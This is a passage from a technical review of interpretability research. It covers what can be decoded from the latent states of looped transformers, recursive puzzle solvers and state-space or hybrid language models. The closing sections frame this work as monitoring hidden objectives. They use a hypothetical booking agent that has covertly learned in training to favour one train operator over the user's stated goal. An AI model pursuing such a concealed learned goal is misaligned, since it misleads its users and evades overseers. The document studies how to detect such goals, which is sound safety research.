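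They also found that a single pass tends to go through the same stages as an ordinary transformer. It mixes information between tokens, builds up a representation, and then refines the next-token prediction. A pass therefore looks more like running a whole network again than like writing the next line of a solution. But the stages are defined by statistics about attention and accuracy, and two passes with identical statistics could still hold different numbers. Probes trained to answer science questions from Huginn's state got better for about ten passes and then levelled off. The study describes how the states move and doesn't decode any intermediate value, plan or frontier from them. It does limit where these could be found, because a state that has stopped changing can't be taking further steps.

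### A Jacobian lens for loops

The Jacobian lens estimates which words a vector makes more likely, on average over many prompts. In September 2026, Wang and Reid adapted it to looped models in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* by counting each application of a layer as a separate layer. Ouro-2.6B runs 48 layers four times, so it counts as 192 layers, and Huginn counts as 68 when run for 16 passes. Wang and Reid could then choose any later layer as the target, where the lens measures a vector's effect.

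When Wang and Reid used the last layer as the lens's target, as one would in an ordinary transformer, the lens showed only punctuation throughout Ouro's first three loops. Meaningful words appeared from the second loop on when they instead targeted the end of the loop each layer was in. A small change to the state has much the same effect on a nearby target whatever the prompt, but its effect on a distant target depends on the prompt and largely cancels out when averaged across prompts. Huginn's lenses worked only within one or two passes of their target, so Wang and Reid fitted one for the end of every pass.

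Their clearest example is a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. In Ouro's first loop, the lens showed "boots", "footwear" and "shoe". In the second, it showed "Italy", an unwritten intermediate value that was not in the prompt, and the word remained through the fourth. When the riddle asked about the currency before 2002, Ouro correctly answered with the lira. Traces of the tempting wrong answer, "euro", fell from 259 to 188 between the second loop and the last, while traces of "Italy" rose from 177 to 390 over the four loops. The model might have been dropping one candidate in favour of another, though "euro" could also be a simple association with the year.

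Wang and Reid also tested whether the model uses such concepts. They replaced one concept's direction in the state with another's and checked whether the answer changed to match. In Ouro, it did in 38% of trials when they made the swap in loops two, three and four, but in only 21% when they made it in loop two alone. After a swap in loop two, the later loops tended to recompute the original concept from the question. Ouro's loops seem to pass concepts on indirectly. Each loop ends by converting its results into a state close to output words, and the next loop converts them back.

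In Huginn, content seemed to last much longer. Given "The capital city of the country famous for sushi is", the state pointed to "Tokyo" from the second or third pass through the sixteenth. But Tokyo is the answer, and the intermediate value would be Japan. On the pre-2002 riddle, Huginn answered "euro", and Italy hardly appeared in its state. The intermediate value was easier to find when the question asked for the currency of the country with the Eiffel Tower, where "French" was readable by the third pass.

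However, Huginn recomputed Tokyo from the prompt on each pass. When Wang and Reid cut off the prompt input halfway through, the answer's typical rank fell from 11 to 2,749 within one pass and soon to around 40,000, no better than chance. When they swapped in the encoding of a different prompt, the model gave the new prompt's answer in all 30 trials, even with the swap at pass 12 of 16. The state keeps information from only about its last two passes, and the model recomputes everything else from the prompt. If such a state contained an objective, the model would presumably have to recompute it on each pass too.

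Numbers have been harder to find with probes than countries have. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, showed that a standard probe at the last token before the answer can miss even a digit copied from the question. He made sets of ten prompts that differed only in one digit, so any difference between their states had to come from that digit. In Ouro-1.4B, a probe that used these differences identified the digit 92% to 97% of the time. A standard probe, which uses one prompt at a time, was right 15% to 23% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Irrelevant numbers and colour words left similar traces, so a probe that finds a sum may only be detecting the numbers being added.

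Using stricter tests, Merin found a faint trace in Ouro-1.4B of a sum the model had not written out. Replacing this trace changed the answer in 4% of cases, compared with 0.3% for a random replacement. He considers it unresolved whether the model uses the sum.

### Why some states are readable

Wang and Reid also applied the plain logit lens, with no Jacobian, and counted how often its top word was the token the model produced next. They included Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer, for comparison.

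| Model | During the computation | Where the output head reads the state |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | At most 9% (layers 8 to 40) | Not reported |
| Ouro-2.6B | 1–7% in the middle of a loop | 64–71% at the ends of loops |
| Huginn | 15–25% in every pass | 63% after the coda |

The pattern follows how each model was trained. Ouro's training applies the output head, which turns a state into word scores, at the end of every loop and penalizes wrong predictions there. Those are the places where its states are readable. Huginn's training scores only the final output, but the number of passes before that output is random, averaging 32. The same head therefore has to decode states from many different depths, which probably makes all of them slightly readable.

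Training pressure on the output head seems to make states readable. If so, a state's readability doesn't show that the model is reasoning there, and unreadable states may still hold a lot of information. For example, "Italy" was present in the middle of Ouro's loops, where the logit lens recovers almost nothing. CODI's results also hint at this effect of training, since its thoughts were readable only when the same weights had also learned to write out the steps. The explanation is still inferred from three models that also differ in size and training data. Confirming it would require training otherwise identical looped models with and without scoring at each loop.

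The head predicts the next token, so a state shaped by this pressure will contain a readable draft of that token but may not show how the model arrived at it.

A related limitation of the Jacobian lens is that it can't detect content that isn't currently affecting the output, because it is built entirely from a state's influence on the target. When Wang and Reid asked the models to bring a concept to mind while doing something else, the lens didn't detect the concept in any of them. The result can't distinguish a concept that was absent from one that was present but not affecting the output. This limitation matters for objectives, which may have no visible effect until circumstances change.

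### Eight models, mostly decided on the first pass

*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska et al., October 2026) compared eight looped models. Five of them, LoopUS and four versions of Ouro, take in the prompt once and carry it through the loop. The other three, Huginn, Parcae and a converted OLMo, receive the prompt again on every pass. After each pass, the researchers ran the state through the model's own output path, so they did not need a separate lens. For each answer token, they then found the first pass after which the top word never changed.

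In six of the eight models, 76% to 89% of tokens were decided on the first pass. Between 73% and 88% of the change in the predicted probabilities came after that point and only raised the probability of a word the model had already chosen. LoopUS needed two passes for nearly all its tokens. Huginn had decided only a third of its tokens after one pass and took 8 to 11 of its 16 passes to reach 90%.

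Problem difficulty had little effect on how often the top word changed across loops. Between the easiest and hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, the number of changes per token rose or fell by less than 0.08. Wang and Reid did find that the boot riddle took Ouro more loops than an easy question about Paris, but they picked questions where a single token depends on an unwritten step. In a long solution, most tokens follow easily from the text before them, so the few that need more computation would barely affect the average.

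More passes also don't always help. Olszowiec and colleagues scored each pass on how well it predicted the next word of the prompt. The basic Ouro models, trained with four passes, did best at the third or fourth and got worse when run for six. The versions tuned for reasoning usually did best at the first or second, and later passes spoiled more guesses than they corrected. Only Huginn improved steadily, from 45% to 62%.

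Attention heads kept the same roles on every pass, which should make looped models easier to study, since whatever a researcher learns about a head on one pass should largely hold on the others. But the study tracked output words throughout, so a change in Huginn's top word could mean that the model moved from an intermediate step to its result, or just that it replaced a bad guess with a better one.

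### A draft answer and a working memory

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), both from 2025, are looped networks that solve puzzles. They take in a whole grid, such as an unfinished Sudoku or a maze, and output the completed grid rather than text. HRM has 27 million parameters and learned from about 1,000 puzzles, yet it solved 55% of a set of very hard Sudokus. The language models in the comparison solved none of them.

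HRM keeps two states. It updates the low-level state several times, then the high-level state once, and repeats:

$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L + z_H + x) \ \text{(several times)}, \qquad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_L + z_H)$$

Here x is the encoded puzzle, and the output comes from z_H. A segment is one full round of these updates, and the model runs up to 16 segments. The design draws on ideas about fast and slow processes in the brain. The slow high-level state is meant for abstract planning, and the fast low-level state for detailed computation.

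In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) proposed a simpler reading in which the high-level state is the current answer and the low-level state is working memory that helps to improve it, much like a chain of thought. The model needs the working memory to keep track of how it reached its answer, and without a separate answer state it would have to store the answer there too. Her model, TRM, builds on this idea. It uses one two-layer network to update both states and solved 87.4% of the same Sudokus. Carrying only one state between segments reduced accuracy to 71.9%, and splitting the working memory into several parts reduced it to 77.6%.

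In a worked example, applying the output head to z_H gave a Sudoku solution, and applying it to z_L did not. This is expected because training applies the head to z_H after every segment and never to z_L. Training made z_H readable, as it did the states at the ends of Ouro's loops. The working memory, z_L, has no such decoder, and describing it as a chain of thought doesn't establish what it contains.

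The accuracy figures may have another explanation. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) argues that the answer state helps because it changes slowly and with a delay, which prevents overfitting. With a single, directly updated state, its version of TRM solved over 99% of the training puzzles but only 52.5% to 57.4% of the test puzzles. If that is right, the advantage of two states is not evidence that one holds an answer and the other holds the reasoning behind it.

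### Guessing or refining?

In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (January 2026), Ren and Liu tracked HRM's error on individual Sudokus. Averaged over many puzzles, the error fell smoothly from segment to segment. On a single puzzle, it usually dropped a little, stayed flat for a long time, and then either fell to zero almost at once or never reached it. Averaging can hide these sudden drops. If 16 puzzles were each solved in one jump, each at a different segment, the average error would still fall in 16 even steps.

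They plotted the path of the latent state in two dimensions and saw four patterns. Some puzzles the model solved almost immediately. On others the state lingered in one place before leaping to the solution, wandered without settling, or settled on a wrong answer and stayed there. The wrong resting places seem to be grids that nearly work. Ren and Liu scored each decoded grid by its repeated digits:

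$$E(\hat{y}) = \sum_{u} \sum_{d=1}^{9} \max(0,\ \mathrm{count}(d, u) - 1)$$

where u runs over all rows, columns and boxes. A row with three 7s adds 2, and a finished Sudoku scores 0. In an example they examined, the score rose slightly on the way from the wrong grid to the right one before it dropped to 0, so a process that only ever reduced conflicts would get stuck. They are careful not to claim that HRM actually minimizes this score.

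Ren and Liu conclude that HRM guesses, settling on the first stable state it reaches, whether right or wrong. In support, they found that more attempts improved accuracy. Renaming the digits in nine different ways and taking a vote raised it from 55.0% to 73.2%. Adding votes from ten saved versions of the model and including some easier puzzles in training raised it to 96.9%. The easier puzzles also fixed a problem where HRM sometimes failed on a Sudoku with a single empty cell.

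"Guessing" may be too strong a word, though. A flat error shows only that the decoded grid isn't improving, and the low-level state could still be making progress that the output head doesn't decode. Voting also helps systems that reason step by step. Ren and Liu decoded a series of draft answers, but no plan or list of remaining options.

TRM seems to get stuck in the same way. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) describes a case where TRM's state returned to the same wrong answer even after a disturbance. Changing the input could remove this trap, because the input determines how the state moves.

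### Is the high-level state a planner?

Miyanishi and Morimura (May 2026) tested the idea of a high-level planner in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*. They added noise to the vector for one cell and measured how much of the resulting change stayed nearby, which for mazes meant within one step along the path. If the high-level state did the global planning, one might expect a disturbance there to spread widely.

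In TRM on mazes, 58% of the change within the high-level state stayed nearby, compared with 3.2% within the low-level state and 2.6% expected by chance. But from one cycle to the next, only 3.9% of a high-level change stayed nearby. The model therefore seems to write to the high-level state cell by cell and spread the information through repeated updates. In both models and on all the puzzles, the high-level state was at least as local as the low-level one.

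This counts against the simple idea of a global planner above a local worker, but it doesn't rule out a plan. The model could store a route by marking each cell as on or off the path. Miyanishi and Morimura also decoded the output after the first step and found that it already contained much of the final solution. In a maze the solution is a route, so in a sense they decoded a plan. But a route was also exactly what the model had been trained to output, and they did not look for a frontier.

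### Readable features that may not matter

Rodrigues and Kang (September 2026) intervened on HRM's two states separately in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*. On Sudoku, setting the high-level state to zero for one step lowered the share of correct cells by 6.8 points at the first step and by 26.0 at the last. Freezing the high-level state after the start lowered the share by 9.1 points, while freezing the low-level state barely lowered it. Copying in the high-level state from another puzzle moved the output towards that puzzle and overwrote some of the given digits.

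They take this as evidence that the high-level state holds a solution that the model gradually refines. The copying experiment supports this well. The growing effect of zeroing is weaker evidence, because the model has fewer steps left to recover when the zeroing comes later, and none after the last step. They call the high-level state a "dynamic plan" at one point, but on Sudoku it holds a partly correct grid, with no order in which to fill the cells.

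Mazes gave a different result. From the fifth step on, copying in the low-level state from another maze made 43% to 56% of valid paths invalid, while copying in the high-level state had little effect until the last step. So on mazes, the model seems to hold the path in the low-level state, which Jolicoeur-Martineau calls working memory, and then transfer it to the high-level state for output, which means the split between answer and working memory depends on the puzzle. Showing that the other maze's path appeared in the output, and not only that the original path became invalid, would have been stronger evidence that the low-level state holds the path.

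Rodrigues and Kang then trained linear probes on the high-level state. The probes predicted whether a cell broke a Sudoku rule with about 88% accuracy and whether a maze path was valid with 95.7%. But removing the directions the probes used reduced the model's performance no more than removing random ones. Similarly, deleting a sparse autoencoder's 50 most active features lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.6 points, compared with 3.4 for 50 random features.

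They conclude that HRM's computation is spread across its state and doesn't rely on a small set of features. They may be right, but removing a single direction is a weak test in a model that keeps rewriting its state. When Wang and Reid removed one concept's direction in Ouro's second loop, the model kept all 42 answers, but it kept only 6 when they removed ten directions. HRM might likewise restore a deleted feature on its next update.

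The two studies of whether HRM guesses or refines conflict less than their titles suggest. Rodrigues and Kang show improvement averaged over many puzzles. Ren and Liu found this too, and saw sudden jumps only in single puzzles. Neither study shows that HRM searches by keeping several partial solutions open and comparing them. Rodrigues and Kang describe maze probes for walls, free cells, cells on the path and valid routes. One could test for a search frontier by training a probe to predict each cell's distance from the start, then checking whether the signal for dead-end cells appears at the right step and fades once the model has found the route.

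## 2025–2026: what the recurrent state of a state-space model holds

A state-space model reads each token once, so any information it uses later must be stored in its recurrent state, whereas a looped model can return to the prompt on every pass. The 2024 studies of Mamba mostly examined what goes into that state and what comes out. From late 2025, researchers worked more on the state itself by projecting it onto the vocabulary, training probes on it and swapping it between prompts.

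### A store of keys and values

One head's state can be viewed as a matrix S that stores pairs of a key k, which serves as an address, and a value v, the content at that address. The layer writes a pair by adding $v k^\top$ to S and reads by multiplying S by a query q. If all the keys have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, a query equal to one of them returns exactly that key's value. In Mamba-2's rule, B is the key, x is the value and C is the query.

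Gated DeltaNet, the linear-attention layer in several hybrid models, first checks what the state already returns for a key and then writes only the correction. Wan, Zheng and Chen (2026), in *SPARE*, give this gated delta rule as

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t \left(v_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1} k_t\right) k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

Here α sets how much of the old state the layer keeps, and β sets how strongly it writes. The bracketed term is the new value minus what the decayed state returns for the same key. If the decayed state returns 10 for a key and the new value is 12, a full-strength write adds 2 to give 12, whereas plain addition would give 22.

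Suppose a head with two-dimensional keys and α = β = 1 stores the courier's travel times. The market has the key (1, 0) and the value 10, and the station has the key (0, 1) and the value 25. The state is then (10, 25), and reading it with the market's key gives 1 × 10 + 0 × 25 = 10, exactly the value stored for the market.

Now the layer stores 45 minutes for the clinic under the key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps both other keys. The state already returns 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 25 = 26 for that key, so the delta rule adds the missing 19 times the key to the state, which becomes (21.4, 40.2).

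| Key | Correct value | Before the third write | After it, delta rule | After it, plain addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 10 | 10 | 21.4 | 37 |
| Station | 25 | 25 | 40.2 | 61 |
| Clinic | 45 | 26 | 45 | 71 |

The delta rule gets the newest value right but distorts the older two, while plain addition gets all three wrong. Some interference is unavoidable because only two directions in a plane can be perpendicular to each other. Real states have more dimensions. The 1.3-billion-parameter models in *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) have 16 heads per layer, each with a 128 × 128 state, for a total of 262,144 numbers per layer.

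In the example, neither 21.4 nor 40.2 can be interpreted without the keys. Wan and colleagues found something similar in a pretrained Gated DeltaNet while trying to make it faster. When they shrank its states to a quarter of their size by keeping the most important directions, its accuracy on a four-choice retrieval test fell from 70.5% to 60.4%. When they shrank the states to the same size by deleting individual key coordinates, accuracy fell to 33.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The stored content evidently lies along directions that combine multiple coordinates, so inspecting the state one number at a time would reveal little.

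### A table hidden in noise

In September 2026, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues recovered such a store from a trained model in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*. The model reads a list of key-value pairs followed by queries. After reading "A 6 B 3 C 7" and then "B", it should output 3. Half of the vocabulary serves as keys and the other half as values, and random tokens fill the gaps between queries.

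They reduced Mamba to a single linear layer, without gates or decay, and trained it on this task. The layer's short convolution combines each token with the one before it, so when the model reads "3", it can store that value under the key "B". When "B" appears again, it serves as the query and the state returns "3". Without the convolution, the model failed completely.

With a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, a full table of keys and values would have over a million cells, nearly all of them empty. The model compresses this table, much as a hash table does, by giving each token a short code that is nearly perpendicular to the others. The resulting state looks random when viewed directly. Koren and colleagues multiplied it by the model's query weights on one side and its output weights on the other, which amounts to trying every token as a query and recording what the model would output. This recovered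 the key-value pairs from the text in nearly their original form.

This method finds the state's contents without labels, a trained probe or knowledge of which pairs the text contained. But it works because the model is linear and has a single layer, which gives a direct path from the state to the vocabulary. In a pretrained model, what a layer reads from its state passes through gates and many more layers before it reaches the output.

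Koren and colleagues also derived how often recall should succeed:

$$p \approx \Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{aN_f + N}} - \sqrt{2 \ln V}\right)$$

N is the state size, D the width of the token embeddings, N_f the number of pairs and V the vocabulary size. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and a is 1 for a single query and about 5/4 for many. The first term compares the correct value's signal with the noise from overlapping codes. The second term grows with the vocabulary because more wrong tokens could outscore the right one.

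With 1,024 tokens, 16 pairs, D = 64 and N = 16, the formula predicts 97% accuracy on a single query. Either halving N or doubling the number of pairs lowers this to 81%. In general, N × D has to grow in proportion to the number of pairs but only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Koren and colleagues prove that no recurrent model with a fixed-size state and fixed numerical precision can improve on this rate.

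The trained linear models followed the curve closely. The main tests used 1,024 tokens and 16 pairs over a grid of values for *N* and *D*. Further tests went up to vocabularies of 50,000 and texts of about 4,000 tokens. Each result is the best of several training runs, which is reasonable for measuring capacity but overstates what a typical run achieves. A full, nonlinear Mamba fitted the curve only after the researchers adjusted *a* by hand. Pretrained Mamba-2 models with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters also lost accuracy as the number of pairs grew, but the researchers did not report recovering a table from these models' states.

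### Sentence vectors that all point the same way

*Lost in State Space* (Wagh and Singh, May 2026) seems to show the opposite. Wagh and Singh hoped the final state of a pretrained 130-million-parameter Mamba would serve as a ready-made summary of a sentence. They averaged the state over its 16 state dimensions and trained a small neural network on the result. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, this probe labelled all 1,043 test sentences acceptable, including the 322 that were not. Repeating the experiment with three random seeds gave the same result.

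The state vectors were also almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9999 across 1,000 pairs of sentences. Wagh and Singh conclude that the probe received a practically constant input and so could only learn to predict the majority class.

However, the same method scored 79.0% on SST-2, which tests whether film reviews are positive or negative, compared with 84.4% for a probe on the layer's averaged outputs. The test is roughly balanced, so a probe could not reach 79.0% if its input were constant. The states must therefore have differed in ways that a probe could use, and the collapse concerns grammaticality.

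Nearly parallel vectors can still contain plenty of information. If every vector has a shared part of length 100 and an individual part of length 1, and the individual parts are perpendicular to the shared part and to each other, the cosine similarity between any two vectors is 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999. Subtracting the shared part would make the differences obvious, but Wagh and Singh's probe rescaled each vector separately, which leaves the shared direction in place. One set of sentence vectors from RoBERTa, the transformer they used for comparison, had an average cosine similarity of 0.9985 but still matched human similarity ratings much better than Mamba's final states did.

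The two studies also read the state differently. Wagh and Singh averaged over the state dimensions, which discards the distinction between keys. In the courier example, averaging would turn 10 and 25 into 17.5. Koren and colleagues instead used the model's own weights, which correspond to the keys. Their model was also trained only to store pairs, whereas pretraining does little to reward a model for keeping track of whether a sentence was grammatical once it ends. A probe like Wagh and Singh's can therefore fail on a state that still holds facts the right query would retrieve.

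### Poorly written or poorly read?

When a Mamba model fails to retrieve a fact, the fact may be missing from the state, or the model may be failing to read it out of the state. In *Beyond State Capacity* (October 2026), Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz tried to separate these explanations. They gave two pretrained Mamba-2 models (8 and 7.3 billion parameters) a name to look up, followed by a long phone book. Because the name comes first, the model could in principle ignore every other entry, so a shortage of memory should not matter.

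Accuracy still fell as the phone book got longer. But inserting the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long phone books. The researchers then replaced the phone numbers with 20 professions and trained linear probes to identify the right profession from each layer's state, which has 1,048,576 numbers. The probes did so more reliably, and in earlier layers, when the entry had the marker. If the model's only problem were reading from its state, the probes should have done equally well with and without the marker.

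Yarden and colleagues strengthened the case by intervening on Mamba's step size, which controls how strongly a layer writes each token into its state. They copied the step sizes for the ten digits of the target's phone number from the run with the marker into the run without it. Accuracy rose almost to the level of the marked run, and the reverse swap lowered it by as much. Enlarging the original step sizes by a constant factor brought accuracy close to 100%, while shrinking them brought it close to zero. The researchers changed nothing at the point where the model answers, so the model could already read the number well enough once it was properly in the state.

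The cause seems to be that, without the marker, the model identifies the target entry too late. A layer sets its step size from the current token's vector alone, so that vector must already indicate that the entry matters. With the marker, a linear probe could tell the target entry from the others after one or two layers. Without it, the probe's accuracy kept improving for nearly ten layers, and the step sizes took several more layers to reflect the difference. By then, some of the layers that matter for retrieval had already written the entry too weakly.

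The experiment also implies that some of the model's recurrent states kept the requested name. These models have no attention, so information about the name can reach an entry hundreds of tokens later only through the recurrent states, and the model could not distinguish the target entry without it. The name acts as a search target, affecting how the model treats each new entry. But the researchers did not decode the name from the state, and it was written in the prompt.

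### Tracing influence through the state

Another approach measures how tokens affect the output through the state, without decoding what it contains. Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model*, borrowed from control theory, which studies how inputs steer a system. In November 2025, they scored each token by its possible effect on its own output and all later ones:

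$$I(k) = \sum_{j \ge k} \left\lVert C_j\, A_j \cdots A_{k+1}\, B_k \right\rVert$$

The terms inside the bars are the hidden attention weights that Ali and colleagues derived in 2024, so the score adds up one token's weights over the rest of the text.

In three pretrained Mamba models, the average score in the last third of the layers was 6 to 11 times the average in the first third. The other findings are harder to interpret. The paper's abstract reports a strong bias towards recent tokens, but its results section reports higher scores for early ones. An early token's score is also summed over more later outputs, which automatically raises it. The published algorithm applies the step size to the decay but not to the writing of input into the state, although Yarden and colleagues later found that the step size at just ten tokens could determine whether retrieval succeeds.

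*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces influence through Gated DeltaNet more exactly. It compares a response's probability with and without selected words in the prompt, then follows each word's contribution back through the state updates to give it a score, its share of the difference. A negative score means the word made the response less likely. The scores show which words affected the response, but not how the state stored them.

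### Swapping states in hybrid models

Hybrid models have both an attention cache, which keeps separate vectors for every earlier token, and a recurrent state. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (September 2026), Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues let models read a context, erased one of these two memories and then asked a question. The table gives success rates (%) with both memories, only the recurrent state, and only the attention cache. Qwen3.5's recurrent layers are Gated DeltaNet, Kimi Linear's are a related type, and Falcon-H1's are Mamba.

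| Task | Qwen3.5-4B | Kimi-Linear-48B | Falcon-H1-34B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value in a dictionary | 100 / 0 / 89 | 99 / 0 / 94 | 100 / 0 / 85 |
| Name the item at a position in a list | 100 / 0 / 98 | 95 / 0 / 91 | 100 / 2 / 96 |
| Answer in the requested language | 97 / 70 / 1 | 94 / 77 / 0 | 96 / 41 / 25 |
| Keep up a persona, such as a pirate | 69 / 49 / 14 | 99 / 80 / 14 | 80 / 18 / 33 |

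Exact facts survived only in the attention cache. The requested language survived mainly in the recurrent state. The persona did too in most models, but not in the two larger Falcon-H1 models.

Erasing a memory puts a model in an unnatural condition, so Afendulev and colleagues also combined the attention cache from one context with the recurrent state from another. Each context had its own dictionary and language instruction. In Qwen3.5-4B, the fact in every answer came from the context that supplied the attention cache, and the language came from the context that supplied the recurrent state. Both the fact and the language followed this pattern in at least 98% of cases in Kimi Linear, but in only 71% to 72% in the largest Falcon-H1.

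Qwen3.5-9B could report an instruction without following it. With only the attention cache, it could name the requested language in English 90% of the time but almost never gave the name in that language. With only the recurrent state, it gave the name in that language 95% of the time.

The state also seems to preserve a list's general topic better than its exact words. After reading words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", Qwen3.5-4B with only its recurrent state wrongly reported in 87% of cases that a related word like "sleep" had been on the list, compared with 10% for unrelated words. With only its attention cache, it never made this mistake. The larger Qwen3.5-27B made it in 29% of cases with either memory alone.

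A requested language resembles an objective in that it persists after the instruction and shapes each word of the answer. But it is a rule about form, and it gives the model no outcome to reach by a different route when circumstances change. The researchers also wrote the instructions themselves and swapped the entire state, so they learned that the state carries the language, but not where it is stored or how to read an unknown instruction from the state.

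They also warn that a failed state experiment could be due to a software error, because many public implementations silently ignore a restored state if the next piece of text arrives all at once. In one model, restoring the state had no effect on the output scores until the researchers fed in the text one token at a time.

### What attention should look up

The recurrent layers nevertheless help with exact retrieval. In *Who Asks, Who Answers* (November 2026), Zeng, Feng and Chen gave hybrid models a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. They ran Qwen3.5-9B on two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions. Just before the last token, they copied the recurrent states of three consecutive layers from the first run into the second. In 99% of cases, the model then answered the first prompt's question instead of the second's. Copying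 the states of two other groups of three layers had no effect.

Since the two prompts had the same dictionary, the important difference between their states was the key named in the question. The copied state changed the query of a later attention layer, so that layer attended to the other key's entry and returned its value. This also explains why Afendulev and colleagues saw no retrieval from the recurrent state alone. In their test, the question came after the erasure, so the model could write the requested key into its state but had no dictionary left to search.

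Removing the recurrent computation in these three layers had a very different effect from changing it. The attention layer put only 6% of its weight on the right entry, down from 83%, but the model still answered every question correctly because later attention layers compensated. The three layers would have seemed unimportant if the only test had been to remove their recurrent computation.

The result carried over between architectures. When a linear map translated the output of these layers in Qwen3.5-9B into the vectors of Granite-4.0-7B, a Mamba-2 hybrid, Granite answered the question given to Qwen in 99% of cases. In the larger Qwen3.5 models, the researchers had to replace the output of several groups of layers together because no single group was enough.

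This state holds which key to look up next. This is close to a subgoal, but a short-lived one, since the prompt repeats the key only a few tokens before the answer. Zeng and colleagues also knew both possible keys in advance and did not try to read the key from the state.

### Features of a single write

A sparse autoencoder, which breaks a vector into features, could in principle show without labels what a state contains. *WriteSAE* (Young, May 2026) adapted the method to recurrent states. A layer like Gated DeltaNet writes the product of a key and a value to its state, so Young gave each feature the same form, which lets one feature replace one write.

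Young tested this at 4,851 positions in one head at each of three layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B. At 92.4% of the positions, replacing the model's own write with the matching feature disturbed the final prediction less than deleting the write did. Even in the layer where replacement worked best, the typical disturbance was 0.40, compared with 1.09 for deletion and 2.02 for a random feature. In a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters, replacement did better than deletion at 88.1% of positions.

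Young also derived a formula for how a small addition to the state should change the score of a later token:

$$\Delta \ell \approx G\, \langle w, q \rangle\, \langle v, u \rangle$$

G is the fraction that survives the decay, w and v are the two sides of the feature, q is the query that later reads the state, and u is the token's output vector. For features in one head of the small Qwen model, the formula explained 98% of the variation in the measured effects. When Young used it to choose new directions to write, it correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall in 84.6% of trials, but it predicted the size of the change poorly.

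Writing a chosen direction into the state three times made a target word more likely to appear in the next 20 tokens. The rate rose from 8.3% to 25.0% over all types of target word, and from 33.3% to 100% for words the model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th. Paulo and colleagues had already steered the states of Mamba and RWKV in 2024, though Young describes the newer result as the first steering of its kind in a recurrent layer.

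The method did not transfer reliably. In a head of Qwen3.5-4B, the features beat deletion only 48% of the time, no better than chance, although the autoencoder reconstructed the state more accurately than in the smaller model. In Mamba-2, the steering had no effect in 3,600 trials. Retraining the autoencoder with a different random seed reproduced fewer than 1% of the individual features, so a feature found this way may reflect that training run more than the model. The features that Young could interpret were also modest. They describe text the model has just read, such as punctuation in numbered lists and fragments of newly introduced names.

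### Plans and future tokens

Researchers have looked for plans in other kinds of network. *ParaScopes* (2025) examined the residual stream of Llama 3.2 3B, a transformer, at paragraph breaks and found about as much information about the upcoming text as one would get by looking 5 to 10 tokens ahead. It found only weak evidence of longer outlines. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reviews earlier work in which probes predicted words four tokens ahead in GPT-2, moves up to three turns ahead in a chess network, and sequences of box moves in an agent that solves Sokoban puzzles.

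A brief literature search found no test for plans or future tokens in a state-space language model, though one may exist. The 2024 chess probes on Mamba measured the current board position, not future moves.

Such a test would need a strong control, because a state that summarizes the text so far will predict some of what follows even without a plan. For the courier problem, researchers could train a probe on the state before the model writes its first step, to predict whether the route will pass through the station or the mill. The question mentions both places, so finding one of their names in the state would not be enough to show a plan. The probe would have to do better than one trained on the question's words alone, and changing the state along the probe's direction would have to make the model write the other route.

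## 2026: from decoded steps to decoded goals

Most of what researchers have decoded from latent states is partial results, stored facts and instructions. An objective is visible mainly when circumstances change, so a single readout cannot establish one.

### A train-booking agent, read halfway

Suppose a latent model works as a booking agent. A user asks it for the cheapest train to a city, and it checks two ticket sites in turn. A researcher reads the model's state after it checks the first site.

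| Site | Departure | Price | Journey | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9:00 | £42 | 170 min | Coastline |
| First | 10:00 | £31 | 130 min | Northway |
| First | 11:00 | £38 | 150 min | Coastline |
| Second | 9:30 | £29 | 165 min | Coastline |
| Second | 11:30 | £40 | 125 min | Coastline |

On the first site, the 10:00 is the cheapest train, the fastest, and the only one that Northway runs. A state that points to "10:00" or "£31" therefore fits at least three objectives. On the second site, each of these objectives leads to a different train. An agent choosing by price switches to the 9:30, one choosing by speed switches to the 11:30, and one choosing Northway keeps the 10:00.

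To count as the agent's objective, the decoded content should persist from step to step. At the second site, "£29" replaces "£31", but "cheapest" should stay. Persistence alone is weak evidence, since the destination city persists too. The content should also predict what the agent books from lists it hasn't seen yet, especially lists where the possible goals would lead to different bookings.

Editing the state is a stricter test. Changing "cheapest" to "fastest" should make the agent book the 11:30 on this list and the fastest train on any other list. If it looks for an 11:30 departure on every list, the edit has specified a particular train rather than a goal.

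Finally, the method should work without a list of candidate goals. A probe trained to distinguish "cheapest" from "fastest" can only output one of those two labels, even when the agent's goal is to favour Northway.

As with the courier's clinic, the prompt already names the goal, so a decoder could pick up "cheapest" from there even if the agent was pursuing something else. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly urge caution about drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network. The most informative case is an agent that has the same request in its prompt but has learned in training to favour Northway.

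A continuous-thought model can also reread the prompt at every step, so its thoughts may not contain the objective. An edit to one thought could fail because the model rereads the prompt afterward.

### A probe for immoral reasoning

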